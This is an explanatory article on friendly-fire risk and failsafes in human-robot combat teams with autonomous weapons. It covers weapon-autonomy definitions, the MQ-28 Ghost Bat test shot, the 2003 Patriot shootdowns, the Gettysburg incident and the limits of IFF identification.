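# Reliability and failsafes of human-robot teams with autonomous weapons

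## What is a human-robot team in combat, and what makes a weapon autonomous?

A human-robot team in combat is a group of people and machines that share a task and a space and depend on each other's actions. The people may be an infantry squad, a tank crew or a fighter pilot. The machine may be a ground vehicle, a boat or an aircraft, and its job can range from carrying supplies to firing missiles. Armed forces want such teams because losing a machine is less serious than losing a crew, and because the machines let a few people bring more sensors and weapons to a fight.

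The arrangement also puts people close to weapons that move, aim and sometimes fire under software control. When such a weapon goes wrong, the nearest people it could hit may well be on its own side. An attack that hits one's own or allied forces by mistake is called friendly fire, or fratricide in much military writing.

A weapon is usually considered autonomous if the machine, rather than a person, picks the target. A machine that takes off, navigates and holds formation by itself is not an autonomous weapon if a person makes every decision about shooting.

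### One engagement from start to finish

On 8 December 2025 an uncrewed MQ-28 Ghost Bat jet shot down a target drone over the Woomera test range in South Australia. Boeing's Australian division designed the Ghost Bat to fly alongside crewed aircraft. Air forces call such a machine a loyal wingman or a collaborative combat aircraft. In the test, it worked with a crewed F/A-18F Super Hornet fighter and a crewed E-7A Wedgetail, a radar plane whose operators direct other aircraft in an air battle.

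The E-7A, the MQ-28 and the Super Hornet took off from separate places, according to Boeing (2025). Once they were airborne, an operator aboard the E-7A took "custodianship" of the MQ-28, meaning responsibility for its safety and for overseeing the engagement. The Super Hornet flew in formation with the MQ-28 to provide sensor coverage.

According to Boeing, the Super Hornet then detected, identified and tracked the target, and the three aircraft shared the targeting data. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Australian MQ-28 CCA Downs Drone in Milestone Air-to-Air Test* reports that neither Boeing nor the Australian military would say whether the uncrewed jet could identify and track the target by itself.

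A person made the decision to shoot. Air Marshal Stephen Chappell, head of the Australian air force, said the custodian in the E-7A gave the MQ-28 the authority to engage and fire. The MQ-28 then adjusted its position and launched an AIM-120, a radar-guided air-to-air missile, which destroyed a jet-powered target drone that the Australian Department of Defence (2025) identified as a Phoenix.

The last step is damage assessment, in which someone has to judge whether the target is destroyed or needs a second shot. None of the published accounts describes who did this at Woomera or with what sensor. That hardly matters on a test range, but in a crowded sky a needless second missile puts another weapon in the air near friendly aircraft.

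### Who selects the target

Governments have not agreed on a definition of an autonomous weapon. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, counts a weapon system as autonomous if it "can select and engage targets" with no more input from an operator after someone has switched it on. Selecting a target here means identifying a particular object or group of objects for attack.

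An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon "designed to provide operators with the ability to intervene and terminate engagements" before the damage becomes unacceptable. It needs no approval to fire and will do so unless the operator stops it.

A semi-autonomous weapon system, by contrast, is meant to attack only "individual targets or specific target groups that have been selected by an operator." Its software may still find, track and rank potential targets, time the shot and guide the missile to its target, provided a person chooses the target. The category also includes "fire and forget" missiles, which search for their target after launch. Crews rely on tactics and procedures to make it likely that nothing else is in the seeker's field of view when it switches on. A friendly aircraft that enters the seeker's view is in danger even if a person chose the target correctly.

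Much of the public debate instead uses terms based on a decision loop. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these terms to the directive's categories. A human "in the loop" corresponds to a semi-autonomous weapon, a human "on the loop" to an operator-supervised one, and a human "out of the loop" to full autonomy. The match is only rough. Unlike the directive, the loop terms don't make clear that a weapon with a human "on the loop" already counts as autonomous.

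By these definitions the Woomera shot was a semi-autonomous engagement, although Boeing advertised it as a display of "autonomous end-to-end combat capabilities." American officials use the word just as loosely. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* covers a 2026 missile shot by another uncrewed escort, Anduril's YFQ-44A. It includes a promise that such aircraft "will not autonomously employ weapons" and quotes a general who was pleased that they can "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters." Both statements can be true if a person decides to engage and the aircraft carries out the steps that follow. This matches Anduril's account, reported by the defence news site TWZ, in which the company's software took in a target track and an operator then tasked the aircraft to engage.

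The same hardware can be autonomous or semi-autonomous depending on how it is used, which makes the two harder to tell apart in practice. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly run a whole mission alone but which users have operated with a person approving each attack. The autonomous and semi-autonomous versions then differ by a setting and a rule, and either can change quickly.

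The other is the phrase "specific target group." The Pentagon counts a particular formation of enemy tanks as such a group, but not a general type of tank. The *Just Security* article describes a hypothetical case in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have since scattered. The directive doesn't make clear whether the swarm may hunt for them one by one. A swarm that searches an area for tanks may also find some that were never in the formation, including friendly ones.

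Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) explain in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* that when a person no longer picks the target, the surroundings trigger the weapon, so whoever activates it does not know exactly what it will strike, or when, or where. To avoid friendly fire, an operator who has chosen one target can check it against the known positions of friendly units, but a commander who releases an autonomous weapon has to check in advance for everything it might meet in the whole area while it stays active.

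### Is targeting software a weapon?

An autonomous weapon can be software as well as the kind of physical object assumed so far, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue in *Defining Autonomy* (2026), published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. They point out that the Pentagon's definition describes a function. When software merges sensor feeds, picks targets and assigns drones to them, the software does the selecting and the drone only carries out the attack. They would therefore count as an autonomous weapon any agent that can select and engage targets without further human action, whether it runs inside one munition or commands many.

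Their main example of such a software layer is Delta, Ukraine's battlefield management system. Volunteers started it in 2016 as a digital map. It now keeps drones out of each other's way, helps tell friend from foe and streams video with AI analysis, in an army that uses around 400 types of drone. The worry about friendly fire is that an error in shared software, such as a wrong position for a friendly unit, can reach every drone the software directs instead of just one.

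The argument works best for software that orders strikes by itself, which Bondar and Mande expect "soon" but do not report as already happening. While a person still approves each target, the software is making recommendations, and the combined system is semi-autonomous at most, though it is unclear how much that approval is worth when recommendations arrive faster than anyone can check them. Their definition is also broad, with no obvious limit. They want the directive to cover any agent in the military whose actions can lead to a kill, which might include a program that sorts intelligence photographs. The *Just Security* article proposes a smaller change, in which the Pentagon would keep the existing categories and state where planning software falls among them.

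The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would make the Pentagon extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The White House had already ordered a revision on 5 June 2026, due within 90 days. A week later Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary that a hurried rewrite could put American troops and allies at risk. The Pentagon had not published a revision by early December, so the 2023 definitions still stand.

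### What is in service in 2026

Most of the armed machines now fighting depend heavily on people. Bondar and Mande estimate that drones fly about 80 percent of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine, and that it typically takes three to six people to run one small attack drone. Software that recognises targets or helps with navigation is routine in Ukraine. Ground robots evacuate the wounded, carry supplies, and lay or clear mines.

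Operator-supervised weapons, such as the Phalanx gun on many warships, have been in service for decades, mainly to defend against missiles and aircraft that arrive too fast for a person to approve each shot.

Fully autonomous weapons are rarer, and claims about them are hard to check. Israel's Harpy, a drone that seeks out and attacks radar transmitters, arguably met the Pentagon's definition in the early 1990s. Ukrainian intelligence has described Russia's V2U attack drone as autonomous, and it can reportedly find, choose and strike a target without an operator. Bondar and Mande write that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, but later that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. Analysts have disagreed since 2021 about whether Turkish Kargu-2 drones attacked retreating fighters in Libya without an operator's control, and the manufacturer disputes that they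 did. Wreckage can show what a drone was able to do, but it is much poorer evidence of the mode the drone was in. US policy does not forbid such weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service, but senior officials have not confirmed whether the country has developed any.

The uncrewed escort jets are not in service yet. Australia has agreed to buy seven more MQ-28s and intends to bring the type into its air force. The US Air Force awarded Anduril and General Atomics its first production contracts for such jets in June 2026, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026).

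### Reliable, robust and safe

Whether soldiers can work beside such machines depends on the machines' reliability, robustness and safety, which people tend to confuse in everyday speech. Reliability is the probability that a system works as required under stated conditions. Robustness is how well it keeps working outside those conditions. Safety means that it does not cause unacceptable harm, whether or not it works as required.

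The Woomera shot is weak evidence of reliability, because it was one success against a target drone on a range. It is hardly any evidence of robustness against decoys, heavy jamming or a sky full of friendly and enemy jets. A reliability figure for the uncrewed aircraft alone is also not much of a guide to the team's reliability. If each of the five steps from detection to damage assessment succeeds 98% of the time, and errors at different steps are independent, the whole sequence succeeds about 90% of the time (0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90).

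A perfectly reliable weapon can still be unsafe. If a radar-hunting drone similar to the Harpy hit every transmitter in a certain frequency band, it would also hit an allied ship that switched on a radar in that band inside the search area, without any malfunction. The Department of Defense calls this an unintended engagement, meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target.

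The designers could respond by making the drone hold fire unless several sensors agree and a person confirms the target again. The drone would then spare the allied ship, but it might also never hit an enemy radar. The Pentagon rules this out as a goal. Its directive calls for an acceptable level of unintended engagements "while meeting mission objectives", which does not mean the "lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets." In a team, a weapon that never fires may also be unsafe. A pilot who counts on an escort to deal with an approaching fighter could be worse off with an escort that doesn't fire than with none, because without one the pilot would have planned differently.

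### Three families of failure

The Pentagon lists human error, coding mistakes, jamming, decoys, cyber-attacks and unexpected situations on the battlefield among the possible causes of failure. Sorting these causes by what breaks down between the people, the machine and their surroundings helps show how a team comes to harm.

In a sensing failure, the machine's picture of the world is wrong. The cause may be a decoy, a false navigation signal, or a scene unlike anything in its design or training. If the shared data at Woomera had described the wrong aircraft, the MQ-28 could have flown and fired flawlessly and still destroyed a friendly jet.

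In a communication failure, people and machine cannot exchange the information they need. Jamming, terrain and distance can cut a radio link, and most of today's drones crash or drift off course without one. Losing the link to the MQ-28 before the E-7A operator authorised the attack would have prevented the shot, but losing it just afterwards would have left the operator unable to call the attack off. A confusing display is also a communication failure, because the data arrives but the person still does not learn what the machine is doing.

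In a control failure, the machine does not do what its operator intends, even when the picture of the situation is correct and the communications link works. An aircraft might fire at the wrong one of two tracked objects, or continue an attack after an order to abort. The cause could be a software fault, a broken part or an intruder in the system.

Human error can cause any of these, and one event can cause several. For example, a jammer that blocks both the command link and satellite navigation cuts an aircraft off from its operator and leaves it without a reliable position fix. The aircraft may then miscalculate where friendly troops are while no one can correct it.

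## How have automated weapons killed their own side?

The best-documented cases come from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when US Army Patriot batteries shot down two friendly jets within two weeks and killed three aircrew. A Patriot battery has a radar, a computer, a control station with a small crew, and several missile launchers. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains that an operator must authorise each shot in semi-automatic mode, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. Automatic mode makes the Patriot an operator-supervised weapon in the Pentagon's current terms.

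Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot on and off for more than 35 years. He says engineers took the logic of its automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where the air is crowded and a radar track is easier to misread. The Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraqi Scud missiles came in too fast for a person to manage each step of an interception.

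*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements in 2003. Nine were successful engagements of ballistic missiles, and the other two, or 18 percent of the total, were friendly fire.

### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003 (22 March by Greenwich time), a Patriot missile destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* summarises the official inquiry. McCarthy's MIT thesis, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (2013), examines the findings at each level, from the aircraft up to the joint headquarters.

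The Tornado's crew stayed high until they were close to the base and then dived towards the runway, a normal way to land in a war zone. Patriot's software identified anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar transmitters, partly by their flight path and partly by the lack of a friendly reply. The diving Tornado met the software's criteria, which were broad because Patriot units serve around the world and have to identify many types of missile. The inquiry board thought the criteria should have more closely matched the threats known to be in Iraq.

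A friendly reply would still have saved the aircraft. Identification friend or foe (IFF) is a system in which a craft proves it is friendly by sending a coded reply to a radio challenge. Coalition forces in Iraq used two versions, the encrypted Mode 4 and the unencrypted Mode 1. The battery sent a Mode 4 challenge and got no reply. The battery's equipment was working, and the board found no evidence that the Tornado had answered any challenge during the mission. The navigator had checked the switches at the right times. The board deduced that the aircraft's IFF set had failed, most likely from a loss of power, and investigators found that certain power failures might not trigger a cockpit warning. There was a procedure for flying without IFF, but the crew had no reason to use it.

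Nobody outside the aircraft had noticed the fault either. The ground crew had tested Mode 4 before the engines started. A British Rapier missile unit, which regularly challenged departing aircraft, logged no fault that day. Mode 4 may still have been working then, or the unit may not have challenged this aircraft, or may have failed to notice that it didn't reply.

The battery could not use Mode 1 to identify the Tornado because the battery's computer did not have the codes. McCarthy treats this as the loss of a double-check, but if a power failure had disabled the Tornado's whole IFF set, the aircraft could not have replied in Mode 1 either.

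The crew needed a source of information that did not depend on the Tornado. A Patriot battery normally receives the wider air picture through a data link to battalion headquarters, but this battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States. Its crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, which McCarthy judges too slow to identify a track in the time they had. The board described the battery as operating "autonomously", meaning that it was cut off from its headquarters, not that a machine was choosing its own targets.

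The codes were probably missing because the link was missing, since headquarters would normally have used it to send both the codes and local settings for the missile criteria. When one event disables several safeguards that are meant to be independent, engineers call it a common-cause failure.

The crew had about a minute to decide. Their rules of engagement let them fire in self-defence even with so little information. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but not how to recognise a false alarm. They fired, and both men in the Tornado died without ejecting. The board found that the computer might have reclassified the track if the crew had waited.

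Caplin (2004), the junior defence minister who presented the findings to Parliament, said the battery's misidentification was the immediate cause but that no single cause was to blame. The board found no fault with the Patriot soldiers.

People well away from the battery could have prevented the accident. Headquarters could have used the radio relay to tell the battery's crew to tighten the missile criteria, and the crew could have typed in the change. Planners could have taken the Patriot sites into account when they set the approach procedures, which the Tornado's crew followed correctly. McCarthy, working from the published reports, points out that the air and land commands had liaison staff at each other's headquarters, but neither command seems to have been fully aware of what the other was doing. The head of RAF Strike Command later asked for an IFF check on every aircraft after take-off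 and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. Either might have alerted the Tornado's crew in time.

### The F-16 and the F/A-18

On 24 March the pilot of a US F-16 received a warning that a radar had locked on to the aircraft, and fired an anti-radiation missile at the source, a Patriot radar near Najaf. The missile damaged the radar but hurt nobody. A person decided to fire, in response to an automated warning that was accurate about the radar but did not identify it as American.

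Commanders wanted an additional check before Patriot fired at anything. According to Hawley's 2017 account, they had batteries put their launchers on standby. The computer could then stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone switched a launcher back to "ready".

On 2 April this precaution failed. Electromagnetic interference produced a false track that looked like an incoming ballistic missile. The tactical director, the officer running the engagement from battalion level, ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, which the tactical director had forgotten or never known, so the first available launcher fired. It launched a PAC-3, an interceptor that turns on its own seeker as it nears its target. Since there was no ballistic missile, the seeker found a US Navy F/A-18,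 and the interceptor killed the pilot.

Hawley's 2007 report gives a simpler version, in which the system misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. If the later account is right, the computer launched at a false target, and a working IFF set in the jet would probably not have saved the pilot, because the system was not classifying the jet. In either version, no person chose the target. The only human order had an effect the officer who gave it did not intend.

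Operators can still abort a Patriot missile in flight. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it found that there had been enough evidence to do so. Hawley calls that hindsight bias. He has a point, because the officer would have had to doubt the track within seconds of launch, and the Army had trained its crews to trust the machine.

After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, barred them from firing, even in self-defence, without specific approval from its own controllers. Patriot fired no more missiles in that campaign. The restriction made friendly aircraft safer, but it also left Patriot largely ineffective, because a ballistic missile often arrives before a crew can get permission to fire. Hawley writes that, luckily, there were no more missiles to stop.

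### What the Army already knew

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, the commander at Fort Bliss, home of the Army's air defence school, asked Hawley's laboratory how crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." He also asked how such accidents had become almost inevitable in his branch.

Hawley traced the cause to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years before the war. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks. Developers looked for technical fixes, but training and procedures largely left out the weakness. Patriot's apparent success against Scuds in 1991 made the Army trust it more, despite anecdotal reports even then of close calls with friendly aircraft. The Army then cut training and put less experienced soldiers in the crews. Its board of inquiry called Patriot "too lethal"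 for "crews trained to such a limited standard."

Hawley had a stake in this debate, because he had warned against the automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper and the accidents proved him right. But the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reached much the same conclusion. McCarthy reports that the board found the Army had set up a largely automatic system for heavy missile attacks and then used it in a very different war. In 30 days, Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each missile. With more than 60 Patriot units watching those flights, there were millions of chances to mistake a friend for an enemy, so even a very rare fault was likely to show up. Mode 4 IFF had also performed poorly in many exercises, and nobody had properly fixed it. The board recommended giving operators more control over each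 engagement.

The evidence against the Army's way of using Patriot is stronger than the evidence against automation in general. According to the published British findings, the Patriot crew in the Tornado case decided to fire. Hawley blames both accidents on the way the Army had come to rely on the automatic mode, but the F/A-18 case is the only one in which he describes in detail a launch without a human decision to fire.

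### The South African gun

On 12 October 2007, during a live-fire exercise at the Lohatla training ground in South Africa, an anti-aircraft gun fired into the soldiers around it, killing nine and wounding 14. The gun was a Swiss-designed, twin-barrelled 35 mm Oerlikon, which can track a target under computer or manual control.

Officials first described a computerised gun that jammed and then opened fire uncontrollably. Foreign headlines soon called it a robot cannon, and writers on autonomous weapons have cited the accident as a software failure ever since. Even the basic sequence of events is uncertain. One early newspaper report said the barrels swung wildly and sprayed hundreds of shells until the magazines were empty, while other accounts describe a single short burst.

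The defence ministry's inquiry attributed the accident to a mechanical failure, which press reports in early 2008 traced to a small sheared pin in the gun's mechanism. Before that, outside experts had suggested a software fault, and maintenance and handling were also disputed. No published official finding shows that software selected a target or sent the gun a command to fire.

If the mechanical explanation is right, this was a control failure, and the gun was not acting as an autonomous weapon. The case still matters for human-robot teams because soldiers working beside a loaded, motor-driven gun are in danger from a broken part as well as from bad software. The usual protection is a physical stop that prevents the barrels from turning towards people, and a switch that cuts the firing circuit if the barrels do so anyway. It is still unclear why no such protection prevented the deaths at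 Lohatla.

### The Gettysburg

Early on 22 December 2024, the US Navy cruiser Gettysburg fired two missiles at two American F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed its target seconds after the two crew ejected. The second missed by one or two plane-lengths. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), drawing on the Navy's investigation, reports that the Gettysburg's crew had also targeted a third jet but did not fire on it.

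The strike group had attacked the Houthi movement in Yemen that evening, and the Houthis had responded with drones and cruise missiles sooner than expected. Commanders switched some of the strike jets to air defence, which surprised the captain of the cruiser Gettysburg. Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been down for about three hours earlier that night. People aboard the cruiser came to believe that all friendly aircraft had landed. They had labelled two of the jets still in the air "unknown", and mistook the first for a Houthi anti-ship missile.

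Several systems that should have corrected the mistake were not working properly. The ship's IFF equipment had been failing on and off for weeks, and the sailors on watch did not know it was faulty that night, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The crew had reduced the cruiser's radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing. The radar plane overhead also had radar trouble.

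The Gettysburg case closely resembles the Tornado case, in that IFF, the data network and the wider air picture all failed together. But a human plainly made the decision to fire. Like the Navy's other cruisers, the Gettysburg carries Aegis, an automated system that combines sensor data and controls weapons, yet investigators blamed the captain most heavily. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) reports that they found his decision "neither reasonable nor prudent" given all the information available.

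Technology did contribute. The investigators criticised the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's systems, and the Navy found that the software problem affecting IFF was "across the board" rather than limited to one ship. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis.

The human safeguards failed too. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) cites a "lack of forceful backup on the cruiser", meaning that nobody aboard challenged the mistake strongly enough. The cruiser had operated with the strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days. After an airman radioed "Stop shooting at us", the strike group's battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. Task & Purpose reports that the investigators also found that the admiral in charge should have prevented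 the shot at the second jet. The two launches were only about a minute apart, so he had little time to act.

### Kuwait and the Strait of Hormuz

Three US Air Force F-15Es went down over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, local time, early in the American war with Iran. Kuwaiti air defenses had shot them down by mistake, according to *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), the announcement from CENTCOM, the US command for the Middle East. All six crew members ejected safely.

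Later reports attribute the shootdowns to a fighter pilot, not to the ground-based missile batteries that phrase suggests. The *Wall Street Journal*, as quoted in EurAsian Times' *Hornet Downs Eagles*, reported that the pilot of a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fired three missiles at the American jets. The pilot may have been responding to Iranian drones, according to AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*. These accounts rest on unnamed officials and early reports. If they are right, the incident does not belong on the list of Patriot accidents, because a pilot chose to attack three times and there is no evidence that automated target selection played a part.

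It isn't clear which safeguard failed. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* could not establish whether the American jets had their IFF switched on, and quotes a former pilot who thought an F-15E would be hard to mistake for an Iranian aircraft. The pilot also said that failing to respond to IFF does not justify shooting at an aircraft that shows no hostile intent. But Kuwaiti forces were on edge after an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at a Kuwaiti port the day before. Iranian aircraft were also a threat. That same week, a Qatari fighter shot down two Iranian bombers on their way to attack an air base, according to The War Zone's *Kuwaiti F/A-18's Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day*.

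In the latest case, on 4 December 2026, the pilot of a US F-16 ejected near the Strait of Hormuz because of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to a preliminary CENTCOM assessment quoted in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026). The incident followed a series of Iranian drone and missile threats. The pilot survived, and it is unclear whether anything hit the F-16. The statement was the military's first public explanation of the loss (Pitas and Lang, 2026, *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*). CENTCOM has not said what kind of aircraft did the targeting or how its weapon was controlled, so the incident does not yet show whether automation played a part.

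### Friendly fire without automated targeting

People also make these mistakes without a computer classifying the target. In the 1991 Gulf War, American fire killed 35 of the 146 Americans who died in action, or 24 percent, by the Pentagon's count. Ground forces killed 24 of the 35, and aircraft killed the other 11. The military had usually assumed a share of about 2 percent for earlier wars, but the congressional Office of Technology Assessment concluded in 1993 that the true share had probably been far higher.

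The 1994 Black Hawk shootdown is a useful comparison because many people could have prevented it. Two US Air Force F-15 pilots were patrolling the no-fly zone over northern Iraq in daylight when they picked up two helicopters on radar. The helicopters were US Army Black Hawks set to the wrong Mode 1 identification code for that area, and the pilots' Mode 4 checks didn't identify them as friendly either. The pilots flew past to look, mistook them for Iraqi Hind gunships and shot both down, killing all 26 people aboard. The crew of an American radar plane had been in contact with the helicopters earlier but did not warn the pilots. Plans for human control of weapons often rely on a trained person's direct look as the last check, but in this case it confirmed the error.

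Better visibility and clear markings don't always prevent friendly fire. In March 2001 a Navy F/A-18 pilot mistook an observation post at Kuwait's Udairi Range for the target and dropped three bombs on it. They killed five Americans and a New Zealander, and an official inquiry named pilot error as the main cause, according to DVIDS, the US military's media service. Six days after the Tornado shootdown in 2003, two American A-10 pilots attacked British armoured vehicles in southern Iraq and killed a soldier. The vehicles carried orange panels to mark them as friendly, but the pilots mistook the panels for rockets.

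### How much the numbers can show

Comparing Patriot's 18 percent with the 24 percent from the Gulf War doesn't show that the machine did no worse than people, because the first is a share of engagements and the second is a share of deaths. A share of deaths depends heavily on how dangerous the enemy is. The Tornado was the only aircraft the RAF lost in the 2003 war, so friendly fire caused 100 percent of the RAF's aircraft losses, which mostly reflects how few aircraft the Iraqis shot down.

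The Patriot's friendly-fire rate also depends on the denominator. Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft in 11 engagements, which is a terrible rate for a commander deciding whether to let a battery fire. Per sortie, the rate was two in 41,000, or about one in 20,000. That is closer to a pilot's risk on an average flight, although flying past a Patriot battery was presumably more dangerous than most flights.

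Eleven engagements is also a very small sample. If each had the same independent chance of hitting a friendly aircraft, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for that chance would run from about 2 to 52 percent. Even that interval assumes too much, because the engagements weren't independent. Commanders changed the firing procedure after the Tornado accident, and the change contributed to the second accident.

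The cases are much better evidence of how such accidents happen than of how often. The Tornado and Gettysburg shootdowns were more than 20 years apart and involved different services and weapons, but in both, a crew mistook a returning jet for a missile while under threat of attack, with IFF failing and a poor picture of the wider airspace. That is good reason to design against this combination, but the cases don't show how often it occurs without a death.

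There is no way to tell whether a Patriot in automatic mode was more dangerous to its own side than the two F-15 pilots who looked at the Black Hawks and fired without a count of the friendly aircraft that crews tracked and left alone. One would also need to know how often crews saw a false or misclassified track and correctly held fire. Armed forces rarely publish such numbers and may not collect them. The Gettysburg crew's targeting of a third jet became known because the Navy was investigating the loss of the first. The Army's inquiry reports on the Patriot shootdowns and the full Defense Science Board study are classified, and the Navy blacked out many of its conclusions about the Gettysburg.

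## How does a weapon tell friend from foe, and how does it get it wrong?

In most of those shootdowns the missile worked, but a crew or a computer mistook a friendly aircraft for something else. Armed forces have two ways to avoid this. In cooperative identification, friends announce themselves through IFF or by reporting their positions to a shared map. In non-cooperative identification, a person or a program judges an object from radar, infrared or camera data alone. A program that sorts objects into categories is called a classifier.

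Cooperative systems can identify only friends and leave everything else unknown, according to *Who Goes There* (1993), an Office of Technology Assessment study of friendly fire. Non-cooperative methods can positively identify an enemy, but only if the enemy's equipment looks or behaves differently from everyone else's.

### Challenge and reply

In an IFF exchange, the shooter's equipment sends a coded challenge to the target's transponder, a radio that answers automatically. The transponder checks the code before it replies. The shooter's equipment then checks the reply and, if it is valid, marks the track as friendly on a display.

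The interrogator and the transponder must share secret keys that change often. Otherwise an enemy could record a genuine challenge and replay it to make friendly aircraft reveal themselves, or fake a reply and fly through the defences. An enemy who captures a transponder with current keys can pass as a friend until the keys next change. Handling the keys is also a nuisance, and some US Army air-defence units in Europe complained in the early 1990s that it was stifling their IFF training.

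The exchange is brief but can fail at many points. Everyone involved in the Gettysburg shootdown had Mode 5, the newer encrypted IFF, and the Link 16 data network, according to the Indian think tank CAPSS (2026). Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) lists the faults Navy investigators recorded. Old IFF data stayed on the screens, Mode 5 symbols failed to appear, and the ship's systems did not match IFF replies to the tracks it shared with other units. By one account of the investigation, the identification systems broke down 11 times a day on average.

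The cruiser's missile system automatically sends a Mode 5 challenge before every shot and will not fire at a target that replies correctly, according to the blog Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. If that is right, a fault in the transponder, radio path, receiver or matching software leaves the system unable to distinguish a friendly jet from an enemy aircraft, and the ship can fire at it.

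After three F-15Es were lost to friendly fire over Kuwait, New Lines Magazine's *A friendly fire incident in Kuwait points to the peril of AI* asks whether all three jets failed to reply or whether people or software on the receiving end missed the replies. If each transponder had an independent 5% chance of failing, all three would fail together about once in 8,000 flights. A shared cause is much more likely, such as wrong codes in all three jets, a fault in the Kuwaiti equipment, or a pilot who never sent a challenge.

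### What a missing reply is worth

A correct reply is strong evidence of a friend because producing one requires the cryptographic keys. Silence could mean an enemy, a dead transponder, an outdated code, a hill in the way, jamming, a civilian, or an ally with incompatible equipment. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that a target's failure to reply "is not positive evidence that it is an enemy."

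When most of the vehicles a force meets are friendly, many of those that fail to identify themselves can be friendly too. An earlier American challenge-and-reply system for ground vehicles correctly identified friends more than 95% of the time within one second, according to the US defence industry association NDIA (2004). Suppose the figure is exactly 95% and a force meets 90 friendly vehicles and 10 hostile ones. The 10 hostile vehicles don't reply, and on average 4.5 friendly ones don't either, so 31% of the silent vehicles are friendly. With 99 friendly vehicles and one hostile, the share is 83%.

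A second challenge helps if terrain or interference blocked the first reply, but not if the transponder has no power, as was probably the case with the Tornado.

A former fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a pilot who gets no friendly reply from an aircraft should then identify it by eye. An automated weapon also needs a next step when it gets no such reply, but there may be no time for one against a fast missile.

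Cooperative systems also help little until nearly everyone has them, and armies have only recently begun to fit them to small drones. Serhiy Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio expert, blames identification problems for cases where Ukrainian anti-drone crews shot down their own side's drones, according to 112.ua's *Why Ukraine's Anti-Drone Systems Sometimes Target Their Own UAVs*. The crews have very little time to decide. Interceptor pilots also make the opposite error, often hesitating to attack an unfamiliar aircraft in case it is expensive.

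Ukraine and Russia are both working on electronic tags that identify friendly drones. Ukraine's UA DroneID, which two Ukrainian developers presented at a 2025 exhibition, identifies friendly drones securely and coordinates their flights, according to Odessa Journal's *‘Aerorozvidka’ and Cossack Labs unveil UA droneID to identify friend-or-foe*. UNITED24 Media's *Russia integrates friend or foe recognition into battlefield drones* reports that a Russian device weighs under 90 grams and uses the country's national IFF protocol. But if 90 friendly and 10 hostile drones are in the air and only 60% of the friendly ones carry a working tag, the other 36 send no signal, just like the hostile ones. A gunner who fires at every drone without a signal will then be firing at a friendly one 78% of the time. A tag that transmits may also help the enemy find the drone.

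### Positions on a shared map

A force that always knew where all its units were would hardly need identification friend or foe (IFF) systems. In a US Army analysis cited by the Office of Technology Assessment, poor coordination caused 45% of 58 direct-fire friendly-fire incidents from the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam, and target misidentification caused 26%. Shared maps such as Ukraine's Delta are meant to improve coordination. Someone not marked as friendly on these maps isn't necessarily an enemy, because civilians don't report their positions.

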